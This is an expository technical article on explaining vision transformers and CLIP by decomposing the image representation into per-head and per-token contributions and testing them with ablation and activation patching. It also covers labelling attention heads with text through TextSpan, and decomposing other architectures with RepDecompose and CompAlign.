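# Linear decomposition and causal circuit analysis as ways of explaining vision transformers

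## What a vision transformer computes and what there is to explain

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and updates the vectors through a stack of layers until one of them represents the whole image. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design, which changes the transformer, a network first built for translating text, as little as possible. ViTs serve as image classifiers and as the image encoder in many versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

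A vision transformer learns to recognise a zebra through training rather than from hand-written rules. Training sets the network's weights (86 million of them in the smallest model that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe), but nothing in them shows what each one does. Researchers have two broad approaches to explaining a particular answer. Linear decomposition writes the output as a sum and measures how much each part of the network contributed. Circuit analysis replaces parts of the network's internal state, reruns the network, and keeps the connections whose replacement changes the answer. Both approaches depend on the network's architecture.

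### One image through the network

A ViT-B/16, the "Base" size with patches 16 pixels wide, splits a 224 × 224 colour image into 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a learned linear map turns into a vector, also 768 long in this model. The network then adds a position embedding, a learned vector for each location, because the patch vector alone doesn't encode where the patch was in the image.

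The model adds one more vector, the class token, to the 196 patch tokens. Its learned starting value is the same for every image, so it begins with no information about the picture and receives it from the patch tokens in later layers. The model usually computes its output from this token, though Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that averaging the patch tokens works about as well with a suitable learning rate.

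The 197 tokens now pass through 12 layers, each with an attention block followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Writing $z^{l}$ for the tokens after layer $l$ and LN for layer normalisation, the updates are

$$\hat z^{\,l} = z^{\,l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}(\mathrm{LN}(z^{\,l-1})), \qquad z^{\,l} = \hat z^{\,l} + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\mathrm{LN}(\hat z^{\,l})).$$

These networks are open to analysis because each block computes something from a token's current value and adds the result to that value rather than overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream and describe it as a channel through which all layers communicate. Whatever one block adds remains available to every later block unless some later block adds its negative.

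Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. A ViT-B/16 has 12 attention heads in each layer, working in parallel. For each token, a head computes a query, a key and a value, each a vector of length 64. The score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is the dot product of the query of $i$ with the key of $j$, divided by $\sqrt{64}$. A softmax turns the scores for token $i$ into positive weights that add up to one. The head then averages all the value vectors using those weights, maps the result back to length 768, and adds it to token $i$. Every token in a ViT can attend to every other token, whereas a token in a GPT-style language model can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

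The MLP works on each token separately. It applies a linear map from 768 dimensions to 3,072 hidden units (the neurons), then a non-linear function, then a second linear map back to 768 dimensions.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The standard deviation depends on everything in the residual stream at that token, so if one head writes a larger vector, the normalisation shrinks what all the others wrote. Any method that treats the parts as separate has to account for this.

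### From the output vector to a class

After the last layer, the network normalises the class token and discards the patch tokens. An ImageNet classifier then applies a linear layer that produces one score, or logit, per class, and predicts the class with the highest score.

CLIP computes its scores by comparing images with texts. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. Each encoder ends in a linear projection into a shared space. Training raises the cosine similarity of the true pairs in each batch and lowers that of all the mismatched ones.

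The result can classify images with no training on the classes, which is known as zero-shot classification. The user puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}." and runs it through the text encoder to get a vector $T_c$ for class $c$. With $M(I)$ for the image vector, the score is

$$s_c(I) = \frac{\langle M(I),\, T_c\rangle}{\lVert M(I)\rVert\,\lVert T_c\rVert},$$

and the prediction is the class with the highest score. (A learned temperature and a softmax convert the scores to probabilities without changing their order.) Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2% on ImageNet this way, having used none of its 1.28 million labelled training images.

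The wording of the template affects accuracy. On ImageNet, using the sentence above instead of the bare class name raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the text vectors from 80 templates added another 3.5. So any explanation of a CLIP score is relative to the chosen text.

Radford and colleagues point out that the text vectors act as the weights of a linear classifier. The length of the image vector divides every class score equally, so the ranking depends only on the image vector's dot products with fixed text vectors. If the image vector is a sum of pieces, its dot product with the text vector for "zebra" is the sum of each piece's dot product with that vector. The method in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) relies on this property.

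A ViT-B/16 has 144 attention heads, and each draws on 197 tokens when it writes to the class token. The class token's single vector therefore combines 28,368 head-and-token terms, not counting those from the MLPs.

### Where a head reads from and what it copies

An attention head does two things that the standard description runs together. Elhage and colleagues separate them by rewriting the head's output at token $i$ as

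$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at token $j$ and $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight. The weights come from the query and key matrices: leaving out the scaling, $A_{ij}$ is the softmax over $j$ of $x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j$. The query-key part therefore settles which tokens the head reads from. The value-output part, the product $W_O W_V$, settles what the head writes once it reads from a given token. Suppose a head in a late layer gives most of its weight to the patches that show a bird's beak. That is a fact about the query-key part. Whether the head then adds anything that raises the score for "pelican" depends on the value-output part.

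The value-output part is also linear, and the head's only non-linearity is the softmax that produces the attention weights. Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model once to record every attention weight, then running it again with the attention weights frozen at those values. In the second run, the output is a linear function of the input tokens. They showed this for language models with at most two layers and no MLPs, leaving layer normalisation out of the equations. Freezing the attention weights doesn't make a full ViT linear, because its MLPs are still non-linear.

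This separation explains why an attention map, which shows the patches a head weights most, is weak evidence about what drove an answer. The map displays $A_{ij}$ but leaves out $W_O W_V$. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments on this point, most of them from language processing. In one, very different attention patterns led to identical predictions. In another, removing the tokens with the most attention often changed little, while removing some with low attention ruined the result.

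Heads also affect later heads. An early head's output can enter a later head's values and change what that head passes on, or enter its queries or keys and change where it reads from. In the second case, the early head may matter a great deal to the answer while adding almost nothing directly to the final sum.

### Direct, indirect and total effect

Suppose a network has two components, A and B. Both add their results to the output, and A also feeds B. A therefore affects the output directly (A → output) and through B (A → B → output).

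Now replace A's value $a$ with some other value $a'$. If the class score is $a + B(a)$, then:

- The direct effect is $a' - a$. A changes, and B keeps the value it had in the original run.
- The indirect effect is $B(a') - B(a)$. B changes as it would have done after the change in A, while A's own term in the sum stays as it was.
- The total effect is $[a' + B(a')] - [a + B(a)]$. A changes and everything after it is recomputed.

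The total is the sum of the other two, as *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) states for the same kind of diagram. In a real transformer, the sum is exact only if the final normalisation keeps its original divisor.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, give the formal versions and connect them to the two quantities researchers measure. With the normalisation divisor held fixed, a component's term in the final sum equals, apart from its sign, the direct effect of replacing that component with zeros. Replacing the component and rerunning the network gives the total effect. They also note that a component can have a direct effect only if it writes to the token from which the output is read. In a ViT, that is normally the class token, so anything a head or MLP writes to a patch token can affect the output only through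 a later attention head.

McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers in a language model with 7 billion parameters, even though removing a component should also damage whatever relied on it. When they removed an attention layer, later layers often made up for the loss, and in the middle of the network these changes restored about 70% of the drop in the score. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a head whose direct effect is 0.5. If removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have restored about 0.3.

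A component's direct and total effects can differ in either direction. Lieberum and colleagues studied how a 70-billion-parameter language model picks the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice test. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, which the researchers could not fully explain. Another head had a large total effect that was mostly indirect, because it supplied information to the queries of later heads, which then wrote the answer. A ranking by direct effect would understate that head's importance.

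The meaning of "indirect effect" varies between papers. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) uses the term for the whole change in the output when a component takes another value and the rest of the network responds, which is the total effect as defined above. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) follows that usage. In *Circuit Compositions* (2024), the replaced component is a mediator, and the indirect effect is that of an earlier node that acts on the output through it. These usages conflict less than they seem to, because the effect that passes from the input through a component is an indirect effect of the input and also the total effect of the component. Readers can tell which effect a paper means by checking what the experimenters recomputed and what they held fixed.

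### Two kinds of claim

A decomposition supports claims about how much each part contributed to the output in an actual run, such as a head supplying 0.5 of the zebra score on some image. An intervention supports claims about how the output would change if a part were different. Kadem and Zheng make a similar distinction between factual explanations, such as an attention map, and counterfactual ones, such as removing a head.

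Researchers who use causal circuit analysis regard intervention as the stronger evidence, and that seems right when the alternative is an attention map. But a head's contribution to the score is more informative than an attention map, because it includes what the head wrote as well as where it read from. It also shows how the score would change if that term were removed and nothing else in the network reacted. In an actual rerun, the rest of the network does react.

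Claims of the second kind have their own weakness, because "different" is ambiguous until we specify what replaces the component's output. Setting the output to zero can push the network into a state that no real image produces. Mean-ablation replaces the output with its average over a dataset, which removes its information about the particular image. The term "mean-ablation" specifies the replacement but not which effect the experiment measures. Gandelsman and colleagues, for example, replace only terms in the final sum with their averages and leave later layers untouched, so their mean-ablations test direct effects.

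Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations with ones recorded on another input. For ViTs, *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) pairs a clean image, say of a zebra, with a corrupted copy in which an inpainting model has filled in the area where the zebra was. Patching then tests how the network's answer changes when the patched part behaves as though the zebra were absent.

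Patching can target a whole component or a single edge, which is the connection from one component's output to a later component or to the final output. A circuit is a subset of edges or components that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. Finding one by brute force is slow because testing each edge takes a separate run. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports about 10,000 edges even in GPT-2 Small, a small, early language model.

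Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model does, as opposed to how sensible it sounds to a person. Let $\mathcal{M}(E)$ be the model's performance on the task with all its edges intact, and $\mathcal{M}(E_C)$ its performance when only the circuit's edges carry clean activations and the rest carry corrupted ones. Żukowska and colleagues call a circuit faithful if $\mathcal{M}(E) - \mathcal{M}(E_C) \le \epsilon$. Whether a given set of edges meets this definition can depend on the performance measure, corrupted images and tolerance $\epsilon$ that the researcher chooses.

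## Writing the model's output as a sum of contributions

Because of the residual stream, CLIP's image vector is a sum of terms that each come from a known part of the network, and all of them can be computed in one forward pass. Gandelsman and colleagues derived this sum by separating the layers, then splitting each attention layer into heads, and then splitting each head's output by the token it came from.

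### Separating the layers

CLIP reads its output from the class token, so the derivation follows that token alone. Write $a^l$ for the vector that the attention block in layer $l$ adds to the class token, and $m^l$ for the vector that the MLP adds. After two layers the class token is

$$z^2_{\mathrm{cls}} = z^1_{\mathrm{cls}} + a^2 + m^2 = z^0_{\mathrm{cls}} + a^1 + m^1 + a^2 + m^2.$$

Every further layer adds two more vectors. The encoder then multiplies the result by its projection matrix $P$. Leaving the final layer normalisation aside for the moment, the image vector after $L$ layers is

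$$M(I) = P z^0_{\mathrm{cls}} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P a^l + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P m^l.$$

The equation is exact, and for a ViT-B/16 it gives 25 terms: the starting class token, 12 attention terms and 12 MLP terms.

However, each term measures only a direct effect. If layer 1 detects a zebra's stripes and layer 2 uses that information, the sum attributes the result to layer 2.

### Splitting attention into heads and tokens

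Adding up the head outputs at the class token, in the form that Elhage and colleagues gave them, yields

$$a^l = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=0}^{N} \alpha_i^{l,h}\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, \mathrm{LN}(z_i^{l-1}).$$

Here $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the attention weight that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to token $i$ when it updates the class token. The matrix $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ is the head's value-output product, written $W_O W_V$ earlier. Token 0 is the class token itself, and tokens 1 to $N$ are the patch tokens. Applying the projection to a single term gives the basic unit of the method:

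$$c_{i,l,h} = P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, \mathrm{LN}(z_i^{l-1}).$$

The contribution of token $i$ through one head in layer $l$ is the token's vector as it enters the layer, normalised, multiplied by the head's value-output matrix, scaled by the attention weight, and projected into the shared space. A CLIP ViT-L/14 has 24 layers, 16 heads per layer and 257 tokens, which gives 98,688 of these vectors for each image.

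That's far too many to inspect, so researchers add them up in groups. Summing over tokens gives the contribution of one head, and summing over layers and heads gives the contribution of one token:

$$c_{\mathrm{head}}^{l,h} = \sum_{i=0}^{N} c_{i,l,h}, \qquad c_{\mathrm{token}}^{i} = \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} c_{i,l,h}.$$

The dot product of $c_{\mathrm{head}}^{l,h}$ with the text vector for "zebra" is the head's share of the zebra score, before CLIP divides by the vectors' lengths. Because each head's contribution lies in the same space as the text vectors, researchers can also label heads with text.

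Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) point out in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* that the index $i$ in the token sums refers to a token at the input of a layer, not to a patch of the original image. By a late layer, a token that started as a patch of sky may hold information from the rest of the picture.

The token sums also cover only the attention terms. The MLP terms and the starting class token don't naturally belong to any patch. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) replaces these leftover terms with their average over a batch of images and divides that constant equally among the patches. The patch terms then add up to a complete image vector, with some loss of accuracy.

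### Absorbing the final layer normalisation

Many versions of CLIP normalise the class token before projecting it. To keep the terms separate, Gandelsman and colleagues record the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ during the forward pass and treat them as constants for that image. The operation then splits into a scaling and a shift:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} \odot x \;-\; \left(\frac{\mu\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} - \beta\right),$$

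where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The scaling applies to each term separately, so they fold it into $P$. They divide the shift equally among all the $c_{i,l,h}$. The adjusted terms add up to the encoder's actual output.

The equal division is a convention. Because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, one could instead subtract each term's own mean from that term. The total would be the same, but the individual contributions would differ a little.

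Peng and colleagues call the shift independent of the image, which is true of $\beta$ but not of the part that contains $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The scaling also varies, so the projection matrix with the scaling folded in differs slightly from image to image. The sum for any one image is unaffected, but the same head output can be assigned a larger contribution on one image than on another because the rest of the residual stream was smaller.

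The normalisations at the input of each block don't cause this problem, because the sum uses only each block's output, which is computed after the input has been normalised.

### A worked example

Suppose CLIP is classifying a photograph as a zebra (class A) or a horse (class B). The dot product of each term with $T_A - T_B$, the difference between the two text vectors, is that term's contribution to the zebra score minus the horse score. This difference is more useful than the zebra score alone because a head that detects four-legged animals might raise both scores by the same amount, which would not affect the choice between them.

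Say the image vector has four terms, with these invented values:

| Term | Contribution on this image | Average over the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | +0.60 | +0.10 |
| Head 2 | +0.25 | +0.24 |
| Head 3 | −0.30 | −0.05 |
| Everything else | −0.15 | −0.12 |

The contributions on this image add up to +0.40, so the model predicts "zebra". Mean-ablating head 1 replaces its contribution of +0.60 with its average of +0.10. The sum becomes 0.10 + 0.25 − 0.30 − 0.15 = −0.10, and the prediction changes to "horse".

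Mean-ablating head 2 lowers the sum only from 0.40 to 0.39, although head 2 makes the second-largest positive contribution. It adds nearly the same amount on every image, so its output carries almost no information about this one. Ranking contributions by size alone would therefore not show which ones are informative.

Setting head 2 to zero would give 0.15 instead of 0.39. Zero-ablation removes the head's constant offset as well as its information about the image, and the model may depend on that offset to keep the classes in balance. The two kinds of ablation can therefore give quite different results for the same term.

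Experiments of this kind take little compute. Once researchers have stored the terms for a set of images, they can replace any combination of those terms by addition and subtraction, without running the network again.

### Which terms carry the answer in CLIP

Gandelsman and colleagues applied mean-ablation to three OpenCLIP models, which are open reproductions of CLIP trained on two billion image–text pairs. They computed the averages over the ImageNet validation set and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, in percent. In one test they replaced all the MLP terms with their averages, in another they replaced the attention terms in which a head reads from the class token itself ($i = 0$), and in a third they replaced both groups.

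| Model | Unmodified | MLP terms averaged | Class-token terms averaged | Both averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22 | 67.04 | 69.37 | 67.32 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25 | 74.12 | 74.38 | 73.87 |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95 | 76.30 | 76.89 | 76.29 |

Replacing every MLP term with its average lowers accuracy by between 1.1 and 3.2 percentage points. Doing the same to the class token's terms lowers it by about one point, which is why Gandelsman and colleagues concentrate on the patch tokens. In the smallest model, averaging both groups lowers accuracy slightly less than averaging the MLP terms alone, so differences of a few tenths of a point probably don't mean much.

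Peng and colleagues repeated the test on four CLIP models, using averages over a batch. Replacing the MLP terms with their averages lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points. They also replaced all the attention terms with their averages, and accuracy fell to between 0.03% and 0.18%. Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would score 0.1%, so nearly all the information that separates the classes reaches the output directly from attention heads.

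They report that averaging the initial class token lowers performance by 0.3 to 0.7 points. This is puzzling, because that vector is the same for every image apart from the scaling in the final normalisation, so averaging it should change almost nothing. They may have averaged the $i = 0$ attention terms instead, as Gandelsman and colleagues did.

To find the important attention layers, Gandelsman and colleagues next averaged the attention terms from the first layer up to some layer $l$, and moved $l$ towards the output. Accuracy barely changed until $l$ reached the last four layers, then fell steeply. In a ViT-L/14, the first 20 of the 24 attention layers therefore have little direct effect, so the analysis can focus on the 64 heads in the last four.

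These ablations test direct effects only. The MLPs also have a substantial indirect influence, through what the late heads take from them.

MLP terms are nearly negligible for ImageNet accuracy, but they may not be for other tasks. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, classified ten other datasets using only the sum of the head terms, with the MLP terms and the input embedding set to zero. Average accuracy for an OpenCLIP ViT-L fell from 70% to 62%. The drop was larger on some datasets, such as SUN397 (scene photographs), where accuracy fell from 74% to 59%, and MNIST (handwritten digits), where it fell from 54% to 41%. Part of the drop may come from zeroing, which also discards the constant offsets.

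Basile and colleagues then kept only 5% of the heads, about 19 of 384, and zeroed everything else. When they chose the heads whose outputs correlated best with the full image vector, average accuracy was 71%, about the same as for the whole model. Choosing 5% of the heads at random gave 33%. On MNIST, heads chosen using labelled examples scored 85%, compared with 54% for the complete sum. So a few heads can contain the direct information about a task, and on some tasks the remaining terms reduce accuracy.

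### Decomposing other architectures automatically

The derivation above suits a plain ViT with a class token, but other vision transformers need different derivations. Swin restricts attention to small windows and progressively merges neighbouring patches. MaxViT combines two patterns of restricted attention with convolutions, which apply the same small filter across the whole image. Some models average their patch tokens at the end instead of reading a class token. Deriving each decomposition by hand is slow, and the code often doesn't compute the individual contributions separately.

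Balasubramanian and colleagues automated the work with an algorithm called RepDecompose. Deep-learning software keeps a computational graph, a record of every operation that produced a result. RepDecompose starts at the final vector and walks backwards through this graph. What it does at each step depends on the operation it meets:

- At a linear operation with one input, such as a projection, it decomposes the input and applies the operation to every piece. It shares any constant, such as a bias, equally among the pieces.
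- At an operation that sums over tokens or heads, it keeps the summands apart.
- At an addition, such as a residual connection, it decomposes both inputs and keeps both lists of pieces.
- At a non-linear operation, it stops and returns the value as a single piece.

In an ordinary ViT layer, the backward walk first reaches the second residual connection and splits there. One branch enters the MLP, passes through its second linear map, and stops at the non-linear function, so the MLP yields one term. The other branch splits again at the first residual connection, into the attention block and the stream that entered the layer. Inside the attention block, the algorithm separates the heads where the network joined their outputs, and the tokens where the network multiplied the values by the attention weights. It stops at the softmax, treating the attention weights as fixed numbers. Layer normalisation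 isn't linear either, but the algorithm handles it by using the recorded mean and standard deviation, as Gandelsman and colleagues do.

If the walk continued from the attention block's input into earlier layers, it would return terms for one component acting through another, and the number of these terms would grow very quickly. To prevent this, Balasubramanian and colleagues cut the graph at the input of each component, so RepDecompose returns only direct contributions. They also leave convolutional blocks whole, which makes the decomposition of MaxViT coarser than the others.

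In models other than CLIP, the resulting vectors don't lie in a space shared with text. Balasubramanian and colleagues train linear maps into CLIP's space to describe the vectors in words, but the decomposition and the ablations don't require these maps.

### Where models other than CLIP keep their information

Balasubramanian and colleagues used RepDecompose to compare six image encoders. DeiT, Swin and MaxViT were trained on ImageNet with labels, and DINO was trained on ImageNet without them. DINOv2 was also trained without labels, but on a different collection of 142 million images, and CLIP was trained on image–text pairs. The researchers replaced each layer's contribution with its average, working from the last layer to the first, and tracked accuracy on ImageNet.

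Averaging only the last few layers reduced the accuracy of CLIP and DINOv2 to zero. The four models trained on ImageNet lost accuracy gradually and reached zero only after more than half their layers had been averaged. Averaging MaxViT's last four layers hardly reduced its accuracy. In all six models, the first few layers contributed little directly to the output.

Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-trained models store useful features redundantly across layers. Comparing DINO with DINOv2 suggests that the training data matters more than the use of labels, since neither model was trained with labels and only DINO declined gradually. But the test images also came from ImageNet, so the models that declined gradually had trained on the kind of images used in the test, and the other two had not. With only six models and one dataset, we can't tell whether the networks differ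 generally in how they store information or whether the gradual decline reflects a closer match between training and test images.

The finding that only the last four attention layers matter comes from CLIP. Applying it to DeiT would discard terms that still separate the classes. Balasubramanian and colleagues keep the last 10 layers for DeiT, DINO and DINOv2, 12 for Swin and 20 for MaxViT, and combine everything earlier into a single term. They count attention and MLP layers separately, so 10 layers in DeiT are five attention layers, with 60 heads in total, and five MLP layers.

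### Newer uses and newer encoders

Recent work uses the sum for new purposes, mostly in CLIP. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) audits the 384 heads of a ViT-L/14 for demographic bias. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses the terms for individual tokens to find where a concept appears in an image. Concept bottleneck models score an image on human-readable concepts, then predict its class from those scores.

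*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) starts from the same sum but needs no images. It applies singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding a matrix's dominant directions, to each head's value-output matrix. The result describes what a head can write, but not how much the head contributed to a particular answer, because that also depends on the attention weights and the tokens.

Some CLIP models use a ResNet, a convolutional network, instead of a ViT. Their last step is an attention-pooling layer, which combines all image locations into one vector. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) writes this vector as a sum over that layer's heads and tokens. Each row of a head's value-output matrix corresponds to one neuron in the layer below, so the sum splits further into contributions from neuron-head pairs.

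SigLIP 2, a newer image–text model, also uses attention pooling. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) explains that SigLIP 2 has no class token. A learned query vector, called a probe, attends to the final patch tokens and produces the image vector. The paper adapts three existing explanation methods from CLIP to SigLIP 2, mainly by replacing the class token with the probe.

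The same substitution should work for the sum, at least as far as the probe's attention. One would freeze the probe's attention weights, split its output over the patch tokens, and unroll the residual stream of every patch token instead of one class token. This would change what counts as a direct effect, because the probe reads all the patch tokens, so any head in any layer could reach the output without passing through another encoder layer.

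Nobody seems to have published this sum for SigLIP 2 or DINOv3. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) studies single heads in DINOv3, DINOv2 and the original SigLIP by intervening on their attention instead. It found that one SigLIP head sends about a third of each patch's attention to a single patch, apparently because the model has no class token or spare token to absorb it. If the probe does the same, a decomposition by token could assign a large contribution to a patch that has little to do with the object in the picture, depending on what the value-output matrix copies from that patch.

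## Putting names to the contributions

A head's contribution is a list of several hundred numbers, so a statement such as "this head responds to shape" needs a link between those numbers and words. CLIP provides one, because its head contributions lie in the same space as its text vectors. Gandelsman and colleagues use this link in TextSpan, an algorithm that searches a large pool of written descriptions for the few that best account for how a head's output varies across images.

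### How TextSpan picks descriptions

Let $c_1, \dots, c_K$ be one head's contributions on $K$ images, and $c_{\mathrm{avg}}$ their average. A set of descriptions $\mathcal{T}$ defines a subspace, which contains every vector that one can build by adding multiples of their text vectors. Writing $\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}$ for the projection onto that subspace, the variance that the set explains is

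$$V(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}(c_k - c_{\mathrm{avg}})\rVert^2.$$

TextSpan looks for a set of $m$ descriptions that maximizes this. Subtracting the average removes whatever the head writes for every image.

Trying every possible set would take far too long, so the algorithm builds one greedily:

1. Project all the text vectors onto the space that the head's outputs span.
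2. Take the dot product of each text vector with each head output, and pick the description whose dot products vary most across the images.
3. Subtract from every head output the part that lies along the chosen text vector, and do the same to every text vector in the pool.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $m$ descriptions.

The subtraction in step 3 stops the algorithm from picking a string of near-synonyms. Suppose a head's outputs vary in two independent directions, with a variance of 4 along the first and 1 along the second, and the pool has three descriptions (all values invented):

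| Description | Text vector | Variance in round 1 | Variance in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | (1, 0) | 4.00 | already chosen |
| "orange" | (0.8, 0.6) | 2.92 | 0.36 |
| "round" | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

TextSpan picks "red" first. "Orange" ranks second at that step, but mostly because it overlaps with "red". Subtracting the "red" component leaves only (0, 0.6) of "orange", and the algorithm picks "round" next.

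Variance has no sign, so images that push the head's output strongly away from a description can help it rank first, as can images that push the output towards it.

### Heads with and without a clear role

Gandelsman and colleagues ran TextSpan on the 64 heads in the last four layers of a ViT-L/14. They number layers and heads from zero, so L22.H11 is head 11 in the second-to-last layer. For some heads, the first five descriptions share an obvious theme:

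| Head | Role | Some of its first five descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| L22.H11 | Colour | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph", "Image with a red color" |
| L23.H10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects", "Image with four people", "The number fifteen" |
| L22.H8 | Letters | "A photo with the letter V", and the same for F, D, T and X |
| L21.H11 | Location | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus" |
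| L22.H1 | Shape | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle", "An oval" |

TextSpan returns only the descriptions. The role in the middle column is a person's summary of them.

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) notes that Basile and colleagues, who studied the geometry of head outputs, also found late-layer heads that read letters.

Many of the 64 lists have no theme. The first five descriptions for L21.H4 concern dogs, a bridge, the letter R, dramatic skies and castle walls. The list for L21.H7 includes a pin, a thimble, a bookmark, a pen and a picture taken in Rwanda. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: some heads may have no coherent role, the pool may lack the right description, or several heads may have a coherent role only when their outputs are summed.

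The lists also overlap. "An image with dogs" is among the first five descriptions for at least four heads, so even in CLIP a concept can belong to several heads.

### How well the descriptions reconstruct the output

To test whether the descriptions capture what matters for classification, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each of the 64 head contributions with its projection onto that head's descriptions, and replaced all the other terms in the sum with their averages. With 60 descriptions per head, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the unmodified model. Averaging the MLP terms alone lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, so the projections account for only part of the loss.

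However, 60 descriptions is a lot for one head. Each head in a ViT-L/14 computes value vectors of length 64, so its 768-number outputs can vary in only 64 independent directions, apart from small terms that come from biases and normalisation. Almost any 60 independent directions within that space would capture most of the variation. The high accuracy shows that the projection loses little, but it is weak evidence that the descriptions fit the heads.

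Gandelsman and colleagues built their main pool of 3,498 sentences by asking ChatGPT for general characteristics of images. For comparison, they also tried the 3,498 most common English words and 3,498 random vectors. The sentences gave higher accuracy than either alternative at every number of descriptions per head they tested, from 10 to 60. So the sentences are a better match than arbitrary directions for the directions in which heads vary.

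They also tried a larger pool of 28,767 sentences, which ChatGPT wrote class by class for ImageNet. This pool gave higher accuracy when each head had few descriptions, but about the same accuracy with 60 per head, as expected if 60 directions nearly fill the space.

### The label depends on the pool

TextSpan's labels come only from the descriptions it is given, so a property that no sentence describes can't become a label. After the first round of sentences, Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for more examples of patterns they had noticed, such as colours and letters. A head that varies with colour therefore had many colour sentences to match.

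The algorithm also cannot check whether a description makes sense. The first description for L20.H3 is "Intrica wood carvingte", a garbled entry in the pool. Its text vector happened to lie along a direction in which the head's output varied a lot.

A different pool can make the lists much harder to read. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* applied TextSpan to a CLIP ResNet with a pool of the 30,000 most common English words. One head got "slr", "vantage" and "jetta", and another got "salford", "jcpenney" and "chattanooga". The paper's explanation is that each head must encode several concepts because a model has far fewer heads than concepts. That may be right, but single words had already done worse than sentences in the ViT. Because the experiment changed both the pool and the architecture, we can't tell from these lists how much of the incoherence comes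 from the heads.

### Models without a text encoder

Balasubramanian and colleagues use a method called CompAlign to train linear maps from models such as DeiT, DINO and Swin into CLIP's space. If a model's image vector is $\sum_i c_i$, with one term per component, CompAlign learns a separate map $f_i$ for each component so that $\sum_i f_i(c_i)$ points in the same direction as CLIP's vector $z_{\mathrm{CLIP}}$ for the same image. CLIP's text encoder can then be used to describe each $f_i(c_i)$.

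Matching the total isn't enough. Suppose a component varies mostly with shape and only a little with texture. An unrestricted map could shrink the shape direction and stretch the texture direction, and the component would come out labelled as a texture component. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore want the maps to preserve the order of lengths, both within a component and between components. For any vectors $u$ and $v$ with $\lVert u\rVert \le \lVert v\rVert$, and any components $i$ and $j$, they require

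$$\lVert f_i(u)\rVert \le \lVert f_i(v)\rVert \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert f_i(u)\rVert \le \lVert f_j(v)\rVert.$$

These conditions force every map to be orthogonal (a rotation or reflection), up to one scale factor that all the maps share. The argument is short:

- If $u$ and $v$ have equal length, the first condition applies in both directions, so $f_i(u)$ and $f_i(v)$ have equal length too. Since $f_i$ is linear, it must multiply every length by the same constant.
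- The second condition makes that constant the same for all components.
- Dot products depend only on lengths, because $\langle u, v\rangle = \tfrac14(\lVert u+v\rVert^2 - \lVert u-v\rVert^2)$. The map therefore preserves angles as well, which gives $f_i^{\top} f_i = kI$ for some constant $k$.

In practice CompAlign encourages orthogonality with a penalty and doesn't enforce it exactly. It minimises

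$$\mathbb{E}\Big[1 - \cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\, z_{\mathrm{CLIP}}\Big)\Big] + \lambda \sum_i \lVert f_i^{\top} f_i - I\rVert_F ,$$

where the first term measures the mismatch with CLIP, averaged over images, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training needs images but no class labels.

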